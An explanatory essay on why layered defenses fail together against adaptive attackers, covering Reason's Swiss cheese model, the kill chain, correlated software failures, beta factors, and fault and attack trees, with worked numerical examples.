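# Why layered defenses lose independence against an adaptive adversary

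## Two pictures of how layered defenses fail

A layered defense is a series of protective measures, all of which an accident or an attack must get past to cause harm. Engineers and security planners often call this defense in depth. A nuclear power station, for example, has automatic shutdown systems, emergency cooling and physical barriers around the reactor. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment of AI risks written for governments, gives an example from public health, the combined use of vaccines, masks and hand-washing. None of them works every time, but together they cut the risk of infection substantially.

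Each measure in such a series is a layer. A layer's miss rate is the share of attacks or hazards of a given kind that it fails to stop, so a bag search at a stadium may have one miss rate for knives and a much higher one for pills. Two layers are independent if the failure of one gives no information about whether the other fails. An adaptive adversary is an attacker who chooses and changes the attack based on what they know about the defense.

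Layers are appealing because of simple arithmetic. Suppose a warehouse has a guard at the gate, a patrol inside the fence and someone watching the cameras, and each misses one burglar in ten. Out of a thousand burglars, the gate guard misses a hundred, the patrol misses ten of those, and the camera operator misses one of those ten. Together, three mediocre layers fail once in a thousand tries, far less often than any of them would alone.

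The calculation assumes independence at the second step. The patrol misses only ten of the hundred burglars who reach it if those hundred are no harder to catch than burglars in general. If burglars who fool the gate guard are also better at fooling patrols, the patrol misses more than ten, and the final figure is too low.

People who recommend layers seldom check that step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls defense in depth the oldest principle in its field but says that "nobody says what a layer is worth." When layers are independent, adding a few can help a great deal. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a modeling paper on AI-run cyberattacks, concludes that a few more layers, or slightly better ones, may hold off an exponentially larger number of separate attackers. In the warehouse, one more layer of the same quality is enough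 to offset a tenfold increase in burglars, provided it is independent of the others.

### Reason's Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of how layers fail came from the study of industrial accidents. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, studied small everyday slips before turning to disasters. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of Reason's model and its critics, dates it to an evening in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason put holes in them. The planes came from the nuclear industry's habit of thinking in successive defenses. Rob Lee, then head of Australia's air safety investigation bureau, proposed the comparison with Swiss cheese a few years later.

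Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished two kinds of human failure that help bring down a well-protected system. Active failures are errors and rule violations with an immediate effect, usually committed by people at the controls, such as pilots and control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions whose harmful effects stay hidden, sometimes for years, until a local event triggers them. Designers, managers and maintenance staff make most of these decisions. On Wreathall's advice, Reason later renamed them latent conditions, because a sensible decision can also create a weakness.

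Some evidence supported emphasizing the dormant kind. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, had analyzed 180 reports of significant plant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8 percent of them. Most began in maintenance work or in decisions higher up the organization.

Reason wrote in 1990 that, in a highly protected system, the chance that the consequences of one isolated act will get through all the layers is "vanishingly small." An accident needs several contributions that together open a path, and most of them are in place long before anyone makes the final error.

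The version that became famous is simpler. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a short article for doctors in the *British Medical Journal*, draws each layer as a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location." A single hole does no harm, but when holes in many slices briefly line up, a hazard can pass through and cause harm. Active failures open holes that soon close, while latent conditions open lasting ones, such as an alarm that no one trusts or a procedure that no one can follow. Latent conditions also lead to more active failures by leaving staff tired and rushed.

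### Holes with a common cause

Reason never thought that failures came only from holes drifting at random and, rarely, lining up by bad luck, though the 2000 drawing can easily give that impression. If chance were the whole explanation, the warehouse calculation would be correct.

The fuller account is in Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. According to the textbook chapter *James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model*, Reason thought that every organization has latent conditions, which come from "manufacturers, designers and organizational managers." Decisions made at that level affect many layers. In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), Reason restated the model and argued that because a complex plant's layers are spread throughout the organization, only something equally widespread can weaken them all. Reason's candidate was safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs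 of the people who run the organization. A poor culture produces more errors and more lasting holes and, worst of all in Reason's view, leaves known holes unrepaired. For example, shortly before Barings Bank collapsed, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office, but they always had something more pressing to do.

Reason also describes how the Royal Navy, from the early 1860s to the late 1880s, judged its captains largely by how brightly their ships shone. Crews took the massive watertight doors off their hinges and filed and rubbed them until they gleamed but no longer kept out water. A ship has many such doors so that a hole in one compartment will not sink it, but a habit shared by the whole crew could ruin them all.

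AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from the United States government's patient-safety service, gives a more ordinary example, in which hurry weakens three checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient. A technician mislabels the X-ray film, the surgeon does not notice, and staff rush the step of marking the site on the patient's body. The page calls this a common failure mode and adds that in health care the holes in the slices line up distressingly often, more often than they would if they were independent.

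The warehouse example shows how much a shared condition can matter. Suppose the owner has cut staff, so that on one night in ten all three posts are badly shorthanded. On those nights each layer misses 55% of burglars, and on all other nights it misses 5%. Averaged over the year, each layer still misses 10%, so an auditor who tested the layers one at a time would see no change. But on a shorthanded night all three layers miss the same burglar about 17% of the time (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55). Because those nights are a tenth of the year, the three layers fail together on about 1.7% of attempts overall, or one in sixty, compared with one in a thousand if they failed independently.

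Layers also make such conditions harder to see. Reason argued in both 1990 and 1998 that defenses in depth make a system opaque to the people who run it. Bad events become rare and people stop being afraid, and the plant grows too complicated for any one person to know where all the holes are.

### The dispute over the model

Critics have attacked the model for assuming that barriers are independent, which Reason's fuller account denies. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, called it a new version of the domino model of the 1930s, in which one event triggers the next, and wrote that "independence of the barriers is assumed." Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, considered it a relic of a Newtonian view of cause and effect that does not suit complicated organizations.

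Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defended Reason's model by distinguishing it from a row of dominoes, where the first fall is enough to bring down the rest. In Reason's model, the second barrier will normally hold when the first fails, so each failure is necessary for the accident and none is sufficient. Hopkins also replied to Dekker that an investigator can ask what would have prevented an accident without believing that anyone could have predicted it. Hopkins conceded in a footnote that barriers often depend on one another and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down all the others, but wrote that "this is not the fault of the model."

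Hopkins is right about Reason's texts. The drawing is harder to defend, because most people who use the model know only the drawing. Larouzee and Le Coze found that critics had focused on the 2000 version and neglected the others, which is a fair complaint but also a sign that the 2000 version had become the dominant one. They also report a 2005 survey of health professionals who were comfortable with the model, only about half of whom understood the arrow through the holes as a path to an accident. Reason conceded that the model was "irrefutable by standard scientific methods" and had never been meant as a scientific model. It contains no quantities, so anyone who reads a failure probability off the drawing has added the independence assumption themselves.

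The same confusion has appeared in the United States Navy. After the fire aboard the USS *Bonhomme Richard* in July 2020, a U.S. Naval Institute article argued that the disaster had exposed mathematical flaws in the model that most commanders did not know about. Yet the investigation found problems that too many people on board had known about before the fire, including poor training, poor watchstanding and bad management of hazardous materials. In 1998, Reason had blamed culture for known weaknesses that no one corrects. If commanders counted the ship's defenses and trusted the count, they were using the simplified model.

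### The kill chain

Reason's model explains why defenses have holes and why the holes cluster, but the hazards it describes, such as escaping steam, do not search for them. This matters as people apply the model to new fields. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies it to AI safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends it but warns that such methods are unlikely to be enough by themselves because they focus on preventing accidents.

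Chernobyl, one of Reason's own cases, falls between an accident and an attack. The test plan in 1986 required the operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system. Later, improvising as the reactor became increasingly unstable, they disabled its remaining defenses one after another. They meant no harm, but the safety systems were in the way of finishing the test. Reason noted in 1990 that a significant number of accidents happen because operators disable defenses in pursuit of goals that seem sensible at the time. The layers at Chernobyl failed together because the same people disabled all of them for the same purpose.

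The kill chain describes attackers who intend harm. The term comes from the United States military, which uses it for the process of finding a target and striking it. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin applied it to what an intruder must do to attack a computer network. The three analysts, who worked at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, were concerned with well-funded groups that run campaigns lasting years against governments and companies. They divided an intrusion into seven steps, from researching the target to acting inside it. The intruder must complete every step in order, so failing at any one stops the intrusion.

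Hutchins and colleagues concluded from this that such attackers have no inherent advantage, because the defender can defeat an intrusion by stopping any one step. But they added that these attackers keep trying and adjust after each attempt, so the defender gains only by adjusting faster. One example in the paper follows three attempts by a single group over seven months. In December the defenders block delivery of the malicious file and find that it contains a new exploit, a way of abusing a software flaw, that they have no protection against yet. In March the group uses the same exploit but packages and delivers the file differently, and the defenses that worked in December miss it. A defense elsewhere in the chain still stops the attempt.

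The steps of a kill chain are the attacker's, and the defender has a layer only where a working defense opposes one of them. An undefended step takes the attacker some effort but adds no layer. A network with effective defenses at two steps of a seven-step chain has two layers.

### What the pictures share and where they part

In both pictures, a single layer that holds is enough to prevent harm, so both can be used to argue for more layers. They differ in how the chance of passing one layer relates to the chance of passing the next.

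If the holes are random, a miss at the gate doesn't make a miss by the patrol more likely, and whatever reaches the patrol is a fair sample of whatever came to the gate. In Reason's fuller account, the miss rates rise and fall together, because understaffing or a careless culture raises several of them at once. In the kill chain, the attacker also connects the layers. A burglar who got past the gate with a contractor's uniform and a forged pass will show them to the patrol too. The burglars who reach the patrol are the ones with the better disguises, and if they planned well, they chose those disguises with the patrol in mind.

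A burglar who studies the warehouse for a month will notice the nights when the roster is trimmed and come on one of them. On such a night, all three layers miss him about one time in six. The guards and their average miss rates are the same in every case, but the chance of a break-in is one in a thousand if the layers fail independently, one in sixty if they share a roster, and one in six if the burglar knows the roster.

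Reason wrote in 1998 that in a well-defended system only cultural influences are widespread enough to substantially raise the chance that the holes in its layers line up. That may be nearly true for accidents, but it is false when there is an attacker, because one person with a plan can target every layer without influencing the organization's culture.

### Four things an adversary does that chance does not

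An adaptive adversary has four ways of breaking the independence of layers.

1. The attacker picks the attack that the layers handle worst. Someone sneaking whiskey into a concert leaves the bottle at home and wears a soft plastic pouch under a shirt, which beats the bag search, the metal detector and the usher's glance.
2. The attacker goes around a layer. A burglar who sees two good locks on the front door climbs in through the bathroom window.
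3. The attacker disables several layers with one act. A thief who steals an unlocked phone can receive both the password-reset email and the security code sent by text, so two checks on a bank account fall together.
4. The attacker learns from each attempt. A cheap bicycle lock with three numbered wheels has a thousand combinations, but if each wheel gives slightly when it reaches the right number, a thief can solve the wheels one at a time in at most thirty tries.

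Each changes the calculation in a different way. Suppose the concert's three checks each miss one forbidden item in ten, and it is the same one each time. A randomly chosen item then has a one in ten chance of getting past all three, and someone who knows which item to bring is almost certain to succeed. Going around a layer removes it from the multiplication, so the warehouse with an unwatched back fence has two layers and a failure rate of one in a hundred. The stolen phone turns two layers into one. The bicycle lock's layers may be independent, in the sense that the right number on one wheel gives no clue to the next, but the defense still fails because the thief keeps each success and has to repeat only the failures.

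To choose the attack that the layers handle worst, an attacker must know the layers. To learn from a failed attempt, the attacker needs a second chance, which a burglar caught at the gate may not get, and feedback. If a lock gives no feedback, the thief is back to a thousand tries. Some attackers have neither the knowledge nor the patience. Someone who walks down a street trying car doors behaves much like a random hazard, and multiplying the layers' miss rates may give a roughly right figure for that person. A figure measured against that thief is no guide to one who wants a particular car and has a week to get it, so a miss rate should be stated with the attacker as well as the attack.

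## Calculating the chance that every layer misses

The warehouse with the trimmed roster follows a rule that applies to any two layers. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) set out this rule in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* for a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of attack. They wanted to know how to choose two detectors when neither catches everything.

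Layer A misses a fully specified attack x with probability θA(x), and layer B misses it with probability θB(x). The probability that the next attack is x is P(x). Layer A's overall miss rate, QA, is the average of θA(x) over all attacks, weighted by P(x). QB is the same average for layer B.

Suppose also that the defender has kept the layers apart, so that once the attack is fixed, a miss by A has no effect on B. The chance that both miss attack x is then θA(x) × θB(x). To find the chance that both miss the next attack, whatever it turns out to be, average that product over all attacks:

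P(both miss) = Σ P(x) × θA(x) × θB(x)

Someone who multiplies the two overall miss rates does these steps in the opposite order, averaging first and multiplying afterwards. The two answers usually differ, and the difference is the covariance of the miss rates:

P(both miss) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high or low together. To calculate it, we subtract A's average miss rate from its miss rate for each attack, do the same for B, multiply the two differences, and average the products over all attacks. If the attacks that get past A also tend to get past B, the covariance is positive, and multiplying the average miss rates underestimates the chance that both miss. The covariance is negative if B is strongest where A is weakest, and the chance that both miss is then lower than multiplication predicts.

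Suppose nine attacks in ten are type 1 and one in ten is type 2. Layers A and B each miss 5% of type 1 and 55% of type 2, so each misses 10% overall. Multiplying the overall rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%. If the layers miss independently within each type, the true rate is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 plus 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, which comes to 3.25%. The covariance between the layers' misses accounts for the other 2.25 points.

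The error arises because A changes the mix of attacks that reaches B. Out of a hundred attacks, A lets through ten on average, of which 5.5 are type 2. Type 2 attacks are a tenth of what A faces but more than half of what reaches B, so B misses 32.5% of the attacks that reach it.

The numbers are the same for the warehouse, with shorthanded nights in place of type 2 attacks. The error also grows as the defender adds layers of the same kind. With four such layers, the true chance that every layer misses is 0.9%, while multiplying the individual miss rates gives 0.01%.

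### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers learned about this kind of covariance from software. In the late 1970s, some computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. They hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes, so that two versions that each failed on one input in a thousand would fail together on one in a million. Each version corresponds to a layer, and each input to an attack.

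In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another version that had already been through several million tests.

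Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. The program has to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Because of that mistake, one version failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed on all 37 of those. If the two versions had failed independently, they would have had less than a 1% chance of failing on even one of the same inputs. The common faults involved versions from both universities, so the overlap did not come from shared teachers.

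Knight and Leveson had tested only one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and said they did not know whether the result applied to other programs. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had never tested their own programs for independence. A group led by NASA, which included one of the critics, had since tested 20 versions for independence, developed by a method much like the critics' own, and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

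Extra versions still reduced failures. By Knight and Leveson's figures, a single version failed on average on 7 of every 10,000 inputs, and a vote among three failed on 0.4, or about 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about 600 times less often than a single version.

They also found that different faults can cause programs to fail on the same input. Many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the programs. Security layers can also fail together because of different weaknesses. A forged pass may fool both a guard who doesn't know the contractors and a card reader with an out-of-date list.

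### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA's Langley Research Center had worked out a general explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagined a large population of programmers and asked what proportion would get each input wrong. That proportion is, in effect, the input's difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, give the example of an aircraft's control software, for which a landing in severe wind shear is much harder to handle than level flight in perfect weather.

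Two programs picked at random from this population fail independently on any given input, but their failures are correlated on an unknown input if some inputs are harder than others. If one program has failed, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to have failed too. The chance that both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to the next. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, in which case it is zero.

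Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The effect can be much larger. In one of their illustrations, the average program fails on two of every 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, five versions with a majority vote would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but reaching that rate actually takes seventeen versions.

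Layers A and B fit Eckhardt and Lee's model because they have the same strengths and weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, where an input that is hard for one may be easy for another. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the defender replaces B with a layer that misses 11% of type 1 attacks and 1% of type 2, the new layer still misses 10% overall, but it and A both miss only 0.55% of attacks, compared with 1% if they were independent.

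Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way at the time to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. In their view, the degree of dependence between versions has to be measured.

### When the attacker sets the mix

In the software experiments, P(x) described how people would use the program, and nobody chose inputs to make it fail. In security, attackers choose inputs to get past the defenses, so P(x) is partly their decision. The table shows what happens to the original layers A and B as the share of type 2 attacks changes.

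| Share of attacks that are type 2 | Each layer misses | Multiplying gives | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 3.25% |
| 50% | 30% | 9% | 15.25% |
| 100% | 55% | 30.25% | 30.25% |

An attacker who always uses type 2 succeeds 30.25% of the time, which is about nine times the true rate under the original mix and thirty times the rate predicted by multiplication. The rate rose because the attacker took control of the mix, even though no layer changed.

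In the last row, multiplying the layers' miss rates is exactly right again. Only one type of attack is left, so the miss rates no longer vary and their covariance is zero. But each layer's miss rate has risen from 10% to 55%, so a defender who carefully measured the covariance under the old mix, and reported 3.25% instead of 1%, is still unprepared for this attacker.

Two layers that make up for each other's weaknesses are much harder to exploit this way. With the replacement for B that misses 11% of type 1 and 1% of type 2, the joint miss rate is 0.55% for each type, so the attacker gains nothing by switching types.

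### The beta factor

Safety engineers use the beta-factor model to account for failures with a common cause. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other components in its group. K. N. Fleming introduced the model in 1975. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand and Lundteigen call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries.

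Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start once in a hundred tries. Multiplying the two rates gives a 0.01% chance that both fail. If β is 5%, one-twentieth of each pump's failures, or 0.05% of tries, come from a cause that disables both. The other 0.95% are independent and coincide about 0.009% of the time. The total is 0.059%, about six times the simple product. A third identical pump barely helps, because the shared 0.05% remains. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, points out that this calculation assumes a common cause disables every pump in the group. American plant operators now usually use more detailed versions of the calculation, but the handbook still allows the beta factor where data are scarce.

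Engineers can set β with a checklist or estimate it from failure records. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has 37 questions and yields values from 0.5% to 5% for signal-processing units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the safety action. To estimate β from records, analysts at Idaho National Laboratory read failure reports from American nuclear plants and pick out the events with a shared cause. In one such event, at the Sequoyah plant in 1998, packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven emergency feedwater pumps.

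Records like these are a reasonable guide to failures from wear, bad maintenance and other ordinary causes, as long as conditions stay roughly the same. They don't help estimate the chance of sabotage, because someone with a key to the pump room can wreck both pumps in one visit, no matter how rarely their packing has failed at the same time.

Layers A and B illustrate the same problem. Under the original mix, a β of about 27% reproduces the true joint miss rate of 3.25%. Once the attacker uses only type 2, no value of β gives the true joint miss rate. Even a β of 100%, which means that every miss by one layer is a miss by both, gives only 10%, the miss rate of a single layer, and the attacker succeeds three times as often as that. If the defender tests the layers again with type 2 attacks alone, each misses 55% and the right β is zero. A beta factor therefore depends on the mix of causes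 when the misses were counted, as well as on the layers. It remains useful for accidents to a security system, such as a power cut that disables the cameras and the alarm.

### Probability and deliberate attacks

Probability can still apply when an attacker decides what happens. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument about software. Some engineers had objected that probability could not describe software failures, because a program with a bug fails every time it receives the same input in the same state. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that the bug produces failures in this predictable way, but argued that the timing of failures is still uncertain because the operator does not know which inputs will arrive or where the bugs are.

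Littlewood and Strigini made the same distinction for attacks. An intrusion is deliberate, but the system's owner doesn't know who will try next or by what method, so the owner can't predict when an intrusion will succeed. Attackers are uncertain too, because they don't fully know the system. Since many attacks are one-off events, Littlewood and Strigini treated the probability of an attack as a strength of belief, which a person can hold about an event that will happen only once.

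The owner of layers A and B might, for example, believe there is a one-in-five chance that the next attacker knows about type 2 and will use it, and that all other attackers follow the old mix. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.8 × 3.25% plus 0.2 × 30.25%, or 8.65%. The informed attackers are a fifth of the total but account for 70% of that risk. A colleague who thinks one in five is too low can redo the sum with a higher figure. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was one of the main uses of probability in such arguments, because it lets others question an expert's assumptions.

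They conceded that deliberate attacks differ from accidents in some ways. Intruders who find a hole may use it intensively until someone fixes it, so the time to the first break-in is a poor guide to how often later ones will follow. They also thought the figures would be hard to estimate, especially for a single attack by a hostile government, where extrapolating from past statistics is close to impossible. Whether anyone can usefully estimate the likelihood of such an attack is still disputed.

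Their argument shows that a defender may use probabilities, but not that P(x) is fixed. If the defender strengthens both layers against type 2, attackers who were using it have a reason to switch to another type. If they switch, the improvement will have made the defender's earlier estimate of the mix wrong.

### Measuring by type of attack

No one can know θA(x) for every possible attack, so Littlewood and Strigini advised measuring miss rates for each type of attack. The joint miss rate for a type is the product of the two layers' miss rates for that type, plus the covariance within it. The overall joint miss rate is the average across types, weighted by how common each type is. If at least one layer misses all attacks of a given type at about the same rate, the covariance within that type is about zero, and the two layers' miss rates for it can safely be multiplied.

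The types should include conditions as well as methods. Littlewood and Strigini suggested treating the same exploit under heavy and light network traffic as two types, because a busy detector may miss more attacks. The warehouse owner would likewise keep separate figures for short-staffed nights.

Even when the covariance within a type is unknown, two layers cannot both miss more often than the better one misses alone. For the original A and B under the old mix, this limits the chance that both miss to 10%, which is no better than one layer. With the replacement for B, the limit is 4.6%, without any assumption of independence.

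In 2004, most published tests of intrusion detectors gave only averages. Littlewood and Strigini knew of one that split its results into eight categories, and they thought even finer categories might be needed. They noted that attackers control the mix of attacks. Separate miss rates are therefore more useful than their average, because the miss rate for type 2 stays the same however often attackers use it. Against an attacker who knows the layers well, the highest joint miss rate among the types matters most.

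That figure can still be too low, because the defender defined the types and may have grouped together attacks that the layers miss at different rates. Suppose type 2 contains two variants, equally common in the defender's tests. Each layer misses the first variant every time and the second one time in ten. Each layer still misses 55% of type 2, as before, so multiplying gives 30.25%. But both layers miss 50.5% of type 2 attacks, and an attacker who discovers the first variant can get through every time.

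## Mapping routes with fault trees and attack trees

A layer's miss rate matters only for attacks that reach the layer. Layers A and B faced every attack, but the burglar at the bathroom window never reached the front-door locks, and no test of the locks would have revealed the window. Before multiplying miss rates, an analyst needs a map of the routes to the harm and the layers on each one. Engineers use fault trees to map the routes to an accident, and security analysts use attack trees to map the routes an attacker could take. The two kinds of tree look alike, so it is easy to apply the arithmetic of one to the other.

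### A fault tree for a storeroom

Engineers at Bell Labs introduced fault trees in 1961 to study ballistic missiles (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021, *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*). The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the nuclear industry, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) updated that manual for spacecraft.

Imagine a storeroom where a building supplier keeps power tools. The door has an electric lock, and an alarm sounds if the door opens at night. The analyst starts with the unwanted event, the top event, and states it exactly: the storeroom stands open overnight and no alarm sounds. Next the analyst works out what must happen for that event to occur and joins the causes with gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. The analyst repeats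 this for each cause and stops at basic events, which are simple enough to have a known or estimated probability. This lock opens when it loses power, so that nobody gets trapped inside, and the alarm runs on the same supply. The tree looks like this:

- Storeroom open with no alarm (AND)
  - Door unsecured (OR)
    - Storekeeper forgets to lock it: 2% of nights
    - Power cut: 0.1% of nights
  - Alarm silent (OR)
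    - Faulty sensor: 3% of nights
    - Power cut: 0.1% of nights

A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed. This tree has two minimal cut sets. One is a forgetful storekeeper together with a faulty sensor, and the other is a power cut alone. NASA advises analysts to look first for cut sets with a single event, which are often a system's weak points. It also treats a cut set made up of failures in identical parts, such as several valves of the same make, as a warning that the failures could have a common cause.

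To get the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds the results. The storekeeper's lapse and the sensor fault coincide on 0.06% of nights and the power fails on 0.1%, so the total is about 0.16%. Working up the tree one gate at a time would instead multiply a 2.1% chance of an unsecured door by a 3.1% chance of a silent alarm, giving 0.065%. That is less than half the correct figure because it treats one power cut as two unrelated events.

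### An attack tree for the same storeroom

In *Attack Trees*, an article for programmers, Schneier (1999) put the attacker's goal at the top of a tree and the ways of achieving it below. OR gates join alternatives, and AND gates join steps that are all required. Schneier advised analysts to think of every attack on the goal, break each one into smaller steps, and then give the tree to someone else to add what they had missed, over several months if necessary. The analysts then research a value for each leaf, a step at the bottom of the tree.

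A thief wants to take the tools in one night and has three routes:

- Take the tools (OR)
  - Go through the door: $500, 6% (AND)
    - Open the lock: $300, 30%
    - Silence the alarm: $200, 20%
  - Cut through the wall from the empty shop next door: $1,000, 20%
  - Pay the storekeeper to help: $5,000, 50%

At the AND gate, the costs add up to $500. The probabilities multiply to 6%, provided that success with the lock is independent of success with the alarm.

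Schneier explained attack trees informally. Mantel and Probst (2019) note that researchers criticized the trees as ambiguous, but they consider this criticism out of date because later work supplied exact definitions. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), defined an attack as the collection of steps it requires and a tree as a set of attacks. The storeroom tree is a set of three attacks: lock and alarm, wall, and storekeeper. Two trees that list the same attacks have the same meaning, even if they are drawn differently.

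The definition also determines which figures an analyst can calculate by working up from the leaves. The operation at the AND gates must distribute over the one at the OR gates, as addition does over taking a minimum: x + min(y, z) equals min(x + y, x + z). An analyst can therefore calculate the cost of the cheapest attack this way, but not the cost of blocking every attack. Suppose a thief must pick or force a lock and also silence an alarm. Preventing each method of opening the lock costs $80, and an alarm that no thief can silence costs $100. An analyst working up the tree compares $160 for the lock with $100 for the alarm and gets $100. Listing the two attacks first and picking the cheapest remedy for each gives $80 twice, or $160, which is too high because one alarm stops both attacks.

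Steps that appear in several places in a tree cause errors even in cost calculations. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives a tree in which the attacker needs a or b, and also b or c, where the steps cost 3, 2 and 4 respectively. Working up the tree gives a total of 4 because it counts b twice, but the attacker can finish by doing b once, at a cost of 2. This makes the defense look better than it is, as the same mistake did with the power cut in the fault tree.

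### What happens at an OR gate

The event at an OR gate in a fault tree happens if any of its branches happens, so the analyst combines the branches' chances. If the thief's three routes were independent random events, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − (0.94 × 0.80 × 0.50), or 62%.

A thief with one attempt has to choose a single branch. With $600, the thief can afford only the door and has a 6% chance of success. With $1,000, the thief picks the wall and has a 20% chance, and with $5,000, the storekeeper and a 50% chance. The 62% would fit a thief who spent $6,500 to try all three routes and whose failures neither raised the alarm nor affected the next try. Budde and colleagues show the same gap in a small tree that gives 0.455 under the fault-tree rule and 0.35 under the attack-tree rule. They say that many reviews of the subject overlook the difference.

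A fault tree can understate the risk from a thief, even though the fault-tree rule's 62% is higher than any of his real chances. Its leaves measure how often events happen, whereas the leaves of an attack tree measure how likely a step is to succeed if someone tries it. The storeroom's fault tree has no leaf for the wall, since walls do not get holes in them by accident. It correctly gives a 0.16% chance that the storeroom stands open without an alarm on a given night, but that figure does not measure the risk from a thief with $1,000 and a saw, who succeeds one time in five.

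Looking only at the lowest cost or only at the highest chance of success is not enough either. The cheapest attack is the door, which a thief with more money would ignore, and the most likely to succeed is the storekeeper, whom most thieves cannot afford. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) keeps both figures and looks for every option for which no other option is both cheaper and more likely to succeed. All three storeroom routes qualify. A tunnel that cost $2,000 and worked 15% of the time would not, because the wall is cheaper and works more often.

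Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg also separates an attacker who makes one attempt on a fixed budget from one who attacks many similar systems and wants the most successes for the money. A gang that robs storerooms like this one all year would spend about $8,300 per successful robbery on doors, $10,000 on storekeepers or $5,000 on walls, so it would choose walls even if it could afford to pay every storekeeper.

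### Going around a layer

If 30% of intruders defeat the storeroom's lock and 20% defeat its alarm, the owner might conclude that the two layers together let through 6%. That is correct for intruders who use the door, but it doesn't apply to a thief who comes through the wall and meets neither layer. In the tree, the layers on a route sit under an AND gate, and the ways around them are the other branches of the OR gate above it.

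If the owner adds a second lock that only one intruder in ten can open, the chance of getting in through the door drops from 6% to 0.6%. The thieves with $1,000 and $5,000 still have a 20% and a 50% chance of getting in. Schneier gave the example of PGP, a program that encrypts e-mail. Its users worried that their encryption keys were too short, although an intruder could more easily record what they typed. Schneier compared lengthening the keys to planting one enormous stake and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way around would do more good.

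Closing a route completely helps only until the attacker takes the next one. The table gives the chance of a successful theft as the owner closes routes.

| Routes still open | Combined as random events | Thief with $600 | Thief with $1,000 | Thief with $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, wall, storekeeper | 62% | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| Door, wall | 25% | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Door, storekeeper | 53% | 6% | 6% | 50% |
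| Door | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Dealing with the storekeeper improves the combined figure far more than any other single repair, but it does nothing against a thief with $1,000. Strengthening the wall barely changes the combined figure but cuts that thief's chance of success by more than two-thirds. The best first repair therefore depends on which thief the owner expects.

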